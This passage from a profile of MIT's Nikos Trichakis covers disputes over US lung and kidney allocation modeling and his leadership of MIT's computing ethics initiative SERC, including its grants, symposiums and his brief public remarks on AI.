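The five-point increase makes distance count about 59% more relative to the other factors, since the split went from 10 points for distance and 90 for everything else to 15 and 85. Suppose Patient A has 40 of the original 90 points for other factors and 2 of the 10 for distance, while Patient B has 33 and 8. Patient A ranks higher under the original weights, by 42 to 41. Under the new ones, if their relative ratings stay the same, Patient B ranks higher, by about 43 to 41. The actual change may matter more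 or less than this for a given pair of patients, because the OPTN also replaced the formula that converts miles into points.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA in February, with the support of 17 other patient groups, that the OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The foundation cited modeling in which the new weights increased waiting-list deaths, particularly among patients who are hardest to match. It also argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation later criticized both the evidence and the emergency procedure.

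An outside study by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University supports some of these concerns. It modeled the new weights and found that they affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, Respiratory Therapy reported. Patients who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, lost more priority when distance counted for more. Like the forecasts before 2023, these findings come from a model, not from counts of patients who died or received lungs.

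Sinha first stressed the drawbacks of the change but later supported it. He argued that the original score gave hospitals a reason to list patients, and keep them listed, when they were extremely sick, and that more weight on distance would weaken this incentive. He thought deaths on the waiting list might rise for a while, but patients could live longer overall if they received transplants earlier in their illness. He did not estimate the size of either effect. The new weights took effect before public comment on the policy closed on July 3, 2026.

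### How hospitals respond

Sinha's argument relates to a general weakness of this research. A simulator can rerun an old waiting list under new rules, but the doctors in the old data were responding to the old rules. For example, under the current US system, a heart transplant candidate's priority depends partly on treatment, so a hospital can move a patient up the list by choosing a more aggressive treatment, such as a temporary heart pump. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

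The objection applies to the lung work too. The people who place organs can choose to allocate them out of sequence, and a simulator that always follows the list cannot predict those choices. A better ranking also doesn't determine whether a hospital will accept the organ. Trichakis has worked on that decision separately. His 2017 paper with Bertsimas and three others presents a tool that estimates a patient's chance of a better kidney offer if the doctor declines the current one.

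James Alcorn of UNOS, a co-author of the lung papers, has in effect partly replied. In a video that Bertsimas played at an MIT symposium in May 2025, Alcorn said that analysts used to need a couple of months to examine a handful of policies and could now examine thousands in minutes. Faster analysis lets policymakers correct a policy sooner when hospitals respond badly, but it does not help them foresee the response. In the lung dispute, modeling of the new weights existed but the board and its lung committee disagreed about what to do, so the delay was not mainly computational.

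### Kidneys, again

Alcorn's video accompanied a talk on kidneys, in which Bertsimas reported that a new algorithm could complete an evaluation in 14 seconds instead of the usual six hours, according to MIT's *Bringing meaning into technology deployment* (2025). That is about 1,500 times faster, but evaluating a thousand policies one after another would still take almost four hours. Alcorn's figure of "minutes" must therefore depend on running many computers at once or on an even faster method of prediction.

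Later that year, Elijah Pivo, Trichakis and seven co-authors, including Bertsimas and Alcorn, published *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, about the move toward continuous distribution for kidneys. MIT Sloan lists the paper among Trichakis's recent work.

HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) records a mixed reception for the policy. Participants in the consultation thought it promising and more equitable than the existing rules, but some asked whether very small differences in score mean anything, and whether the OPTN should group similar candidates after all. One attendee said that it closely resembled LYFT, or "life years from transplant", a model that the transplant community had rejected years earlier. LYFT was central to the proposal that Trichakis had tried to improve in his thesis.

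After its review of out-of-sequence allocation, HRSA told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until the problems were fixed, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The pause did not cancel the plan, but in January 2026 the OPTN had not adopted continuous distribution for kidneys, and HRSA was reviewing a draft procedure for placing hard-to-match kidneys. UNOS's new contract from December 2025 kept it in charge of the national matching system but no longer included support for the committees that write the policies.

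## Leading MIT's computing ethics initiative, and his statements on AI

Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), the MIT initiative that Trichakis now helps to lead, helped fund the kidney research. SERC began in 2020, works with every school at MIT and tries to build responsible "habits of mind and action" in people who create and use computing systems, according to MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*. It does this mainly through teaching, student projects, small research grants and public events.

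### What SERC does

Much of the early work was on teaching. Under its first two associate deans, the historian of science David Kaiser and the aeronautics professor Julie Shah, people from many disciplines wrote homework assignments, classroom demonstrations and other exercises for MIT courses. For example, a team of graduate students worked with the staff of MIT's largest machine learning course to add material on biased data and fairness to the weekly labs. In the year before Kaiser and Shah stepped down in August 2022, more than 2,100 students took courses with new SERC content, and about 500 students came across it in courses outside engineering, according to MIT News' *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities*. These figures don't measure whether the students later built anything differently.

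SERC publishes much of this material for free on MIT OpenCourseWare. The spring 2026 collection includes a set of cards that help designers think about a product's possible effects, from its inputs to the feedback loops it may create. The cards are meant to stop designers from treating ethics as a formality, and teachers can adapt them to their own classes. SERC has also published a series of case studies twice a year since February 2021. It commissions them from researchers, sends them out for peer review and keeps them short enough for undergraduate classes.

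Students can also work for SERC through its scholars program, which offers 15 projects in the 2026–27 academic year. A postdoctoral researcher leads each project, and titles include "Democracy and AI" and "Aligning AI with the Better Version of You". Scholars work three to five hours a week, and undergraduates earn $16 an hour and graduate students $25, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC scholars program*.

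Since 2023, SERC and MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences have run an annual essay competition on the future of computing. Faculty members read the entries without knowing who wrote them and choose three finalists, who present to judges and a live audience. The winner receives $10,000. The 2026 competition drew 60 entries, and Rachel Sava, a doctoral student in health sciences and technology, won with an essay on AI in devices that connect to the nervous system. Sava asked what might happen if companies sold such devices for non-medical uses, according to the college's page on the 2026 winners.

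### How Trichakis became associate dean

SERC normally has two associate deans. On September 1, 2022, the philosopher Caspar Hare and Georgia Perakis, an operations researcher at MIT Sloan, took over from Kaiser and Shah. The dean of MIT Sloan left suddenly in January 2024. In a talk described in Husband's *Interim Dean Georgia Perakis Provides Updates from Leadership*, Perakis recalled that MIT's provost asked her on a Thursday to fill in and that she started the following Monday. She became interim dean in February 2024 and went on leave from SERC, according to MIT Sloan's *Georgia Perakis*.

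MIT does not appear to have announced Trichakis's appointment, but its dated pages narrow down when it happened:

- He was interim associate dean by July 17, 2024, when SERC announced its first research grants. If he took over because Perakis left, he started between February and July of that year.
- He had lost the word "interim" by June 11, 2025, when an MIT article called him co-associate dean. The change therefore came at some point in the 11 months after the grant announcement.

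Strong evidence suggests that Trichakis replaced Perakis, though no MIT page states this outright. Both are professors of operations management at MIT Sloan. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing listed Trichakis as interim associate dean alongside Hare, which left no place for Perakis. Her SERC post belonged to both the college and MIT Sloan, and MIT Sloan describes his the same way. MIT Sloan's leadership page, *Academic & Administrative Leadership*, now lists Perakis as a deputy dean and Trichakis as the associate dean for SERC. An out-of-date entry in an MIT directory for companies, MIT ILP's *Prof. Nikos Trichakis*, still lists him as interim.

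He had some connection with SERC before he joined its leadership. Happening Next's *SERC Symposium 2023* lists him and Bertsimas as speakers in a session on health, and Farias in one on algorithms and humans. The three wrote *The Price of Fairness* together.

Hare's three-year term ended on September 1, 2025, and the philosopher Brian Hedden succeeded him on January 16, 2026. Trichakis appears to have been the only associate dean for the four and a half months in between. Hedden studies how people should form beliefs and make decisions, and has written about algorithmic fairness, so his interests are related to Trichakis's research on fair allocation, though they work in different fields.

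### Research grants

The grants began in 2024, the year Trichakis took up his post. SERC has awarded three rounds.

| Announced | Proposals | Projects funded | Maximum per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Nearly 70 | 16 | $100,000 |
| June 2025 | Over 65 | 8 | $75,000 |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | 8 | $92,000 |

The number of applications has stayed about the same while the number of awards has halved, so the success rate has fallen from about 23% to 11%. Even if every project received the maximum, the three rounds would have cost just over $2.9 million in total. The grants are seed funding, and Trichakis said in 2024 that he hoped the work would lead to "larger endeavors".

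Professors from across the university choose the winners. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Ethics of Computing Research Symposium 2025* reports that a committee of 20, drawn from MIT's five schools and the college, selected the first group. Two faculty panels reviewed the second round. Trichakis argued that the choices therefore reflected "what MIT collectively considers some of the most promising and impactful research", as quoted in *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars* (Diehl, 2025). A broad panel makes it harder for one department to favor its own work, although a few dozen professors are still a small part of MIT.

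One of the first 16 grants went to Bertsimas and Trichakis for their work on kidney allocation. Park (2024), in *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices*, names Trichakis as both SERC's interim associate dean and a leader of the project, but does not say whether he applied before he took the post or whether he stayed out of the grant decision. Several other winners work on similar problems. Daniel Freund received a grant in 2024 to study the trade-off between fairness and efficiency in humanitarian immigration, and Haihao Lu received one in 2025 for a machine-learning method to reduce the disproportionate burden of property taxes on poorer owners.

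The grants have also moved toward AI. Ten of the 16 projects in the first round had AI or language models in their titles, and the others included a study of genetic ancestry and one of lawmaking in the United States. All eight of the 2026 projects concern AI or the data centers it runs on. Two of them, described by Diehl (2026), in *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*, deal directly with how to check and govern AI systems:

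- Chuchu Fan plans a method for auditing AI systems that advise on high-stakes decisions, before anyone puts them to use. It relies on Bayesian learning, in which each test result updates an estimate of how likely the system is to fail elsewhere. Testing every situation would cost too much, so the method takes the auditor's budget into account.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell plans an AI-assisted tool that helps groups of people write a "model specification" together. This is a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. AI companies usually write their own, and a shared tool could give other people a say.

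In an earlier project, the political scientists Bernardo Zacka and Bailey Flanigan study what happens when an algorithm takes over decisions from a bureaucracy. A caseworker can notice when a rule would produce a cruel result in an unusual case, but an algorithm applying the same rule may not. Zacka and Flanigan call a good fit between a system and people's moral values "moral meshing", and want to find out how to modify AI systems to achieve it.

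### Symposiums and a forum

On May 1, 2025, researchers from the first round of grants gave 15 short talks at a SERC symposium. Bertsimas presented the kidney work. Adam Berinsky and Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski reported on experiments with labels for AI-generated content on social media. They found that labeling how an image was made reduced belief in both false and true posts. Péloquin-Skulski suggested that a label might work better if it also covered whether the post is accurate.

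Lily Tsai described an online platform that uses AI to make public debate more manageable and civil. Her team had tested it only in the lab and was preparing a first field study with the government of the District of Columbia. Catherine D'Ignazio and Nikki Stevens had applied for money to write a framework for involving communities in AI development, and ended up organizing 25 researchers to write more than 20 position papers. D'Ignazio said the group had come together to "contest the status quo" instead of waiting for AI companies to invite them in.

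The companies themselves were present at the next symposium, on April 30, 2026. It included a panel on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions, with speakers from MIT, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hadfield-Menell, the moderator, asked who decides which values go into a system. MIT News' *The crucial human component in computing and AI* reports three quite different answers to the question of what matters most:

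- Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, compared a good AI system to a judge, who should have a sound character but still follow the rules. In his view AI should do what people tell it to do, and use its character to interpret those instructions.
- Flanigan thought the main problem was to settle who is entitled to govern different kinds of AI system in the first place.
- Zacka wanted people to understand why existing institutions work as they do before AI replaces them.

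Gabriel's answer leaves open whose instructions count, the question Flanigan wanted to settle first. According to MIT News, the panelists were generally optimistic about the direction of alignment research.

In the keynote address, Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, discussed how chess programs that play far better than any human can still make poor partners. If a program and a person take turns on the same side, the program may start a plan that the person cannot recognize, leaving them to continue from a position they do not understand. Kleinberg warned that the same could happen wherever an algorithm hands control back to a human. His example suggests that a system's performance on its own is a poor guide to how well it will work with people.

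SERC and the School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences then held an AI and Society Forum on May 12, 2026, with sessions on jobs and democracy. The economist David Autor argued that AI may make a worker's expertise more valuable if it takes over the routine tasks in a job, but makes that expertise easier to replace if it takes over the expert tasks.

In the session on democracy, Chara Podimata of MIT Sloan presented an audit of 12 major language models during the 2024 US presidential election. The models' answers varied dramatically with users' stated demographic group and political leanings, according to MIT News' *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*. Podimata's team was preparing a similar audit for the 2026 midterm elections. The political scientist Charles Stewart was more worried about the days after the vote, when AI could add to the confusion over a disputed result.

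### What Trichakis has said about computing and AI

The opinions at these events belong to the speakers. Trichakis's own published remarks as associate dean are brief, and they come from MIT's announcements of grants and events:

- **July 2024:** He said that SERC was "dedicated to advancing social and ethical considerations in computing" and that the grants should encourage creative work on the field's problems.
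- **June 2025:** He explained that the first grant symposium was meant to show research and also to "invite the community to be part of the conversation".
- **Spring 2026:** After the April symposium, he described SERC's mission as helping to ensure that "ethical reflection and technical progress advance together". He gave as the reason that computing and AI were becoming part of nearly every area of society.
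- **August 2026:** He took the number of grant proposals as a sign of "how deeply the MIT community cares" about the social and ethical effects of computing.

Trichakis mentions AI by name only in the spring 2026 statement, which is also the closest he comes to a general view of how AI should develop. People who disagree about AI policy could all accept it. He did not say what should happen if ethical reflection falls behind, such as whether companies should delay a system or governments should step in.

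Trichakis does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety, catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation. No talk, interview, article or signed statement by him on these subjects turned up. He lists "Fairness and Ethics in Analytics" first among the research interests on his page, but none of the publications listed there are about AI safety or AI regulation. His most direct work on ethics and machine learning is the ethics-by-design paper on organ allocation.
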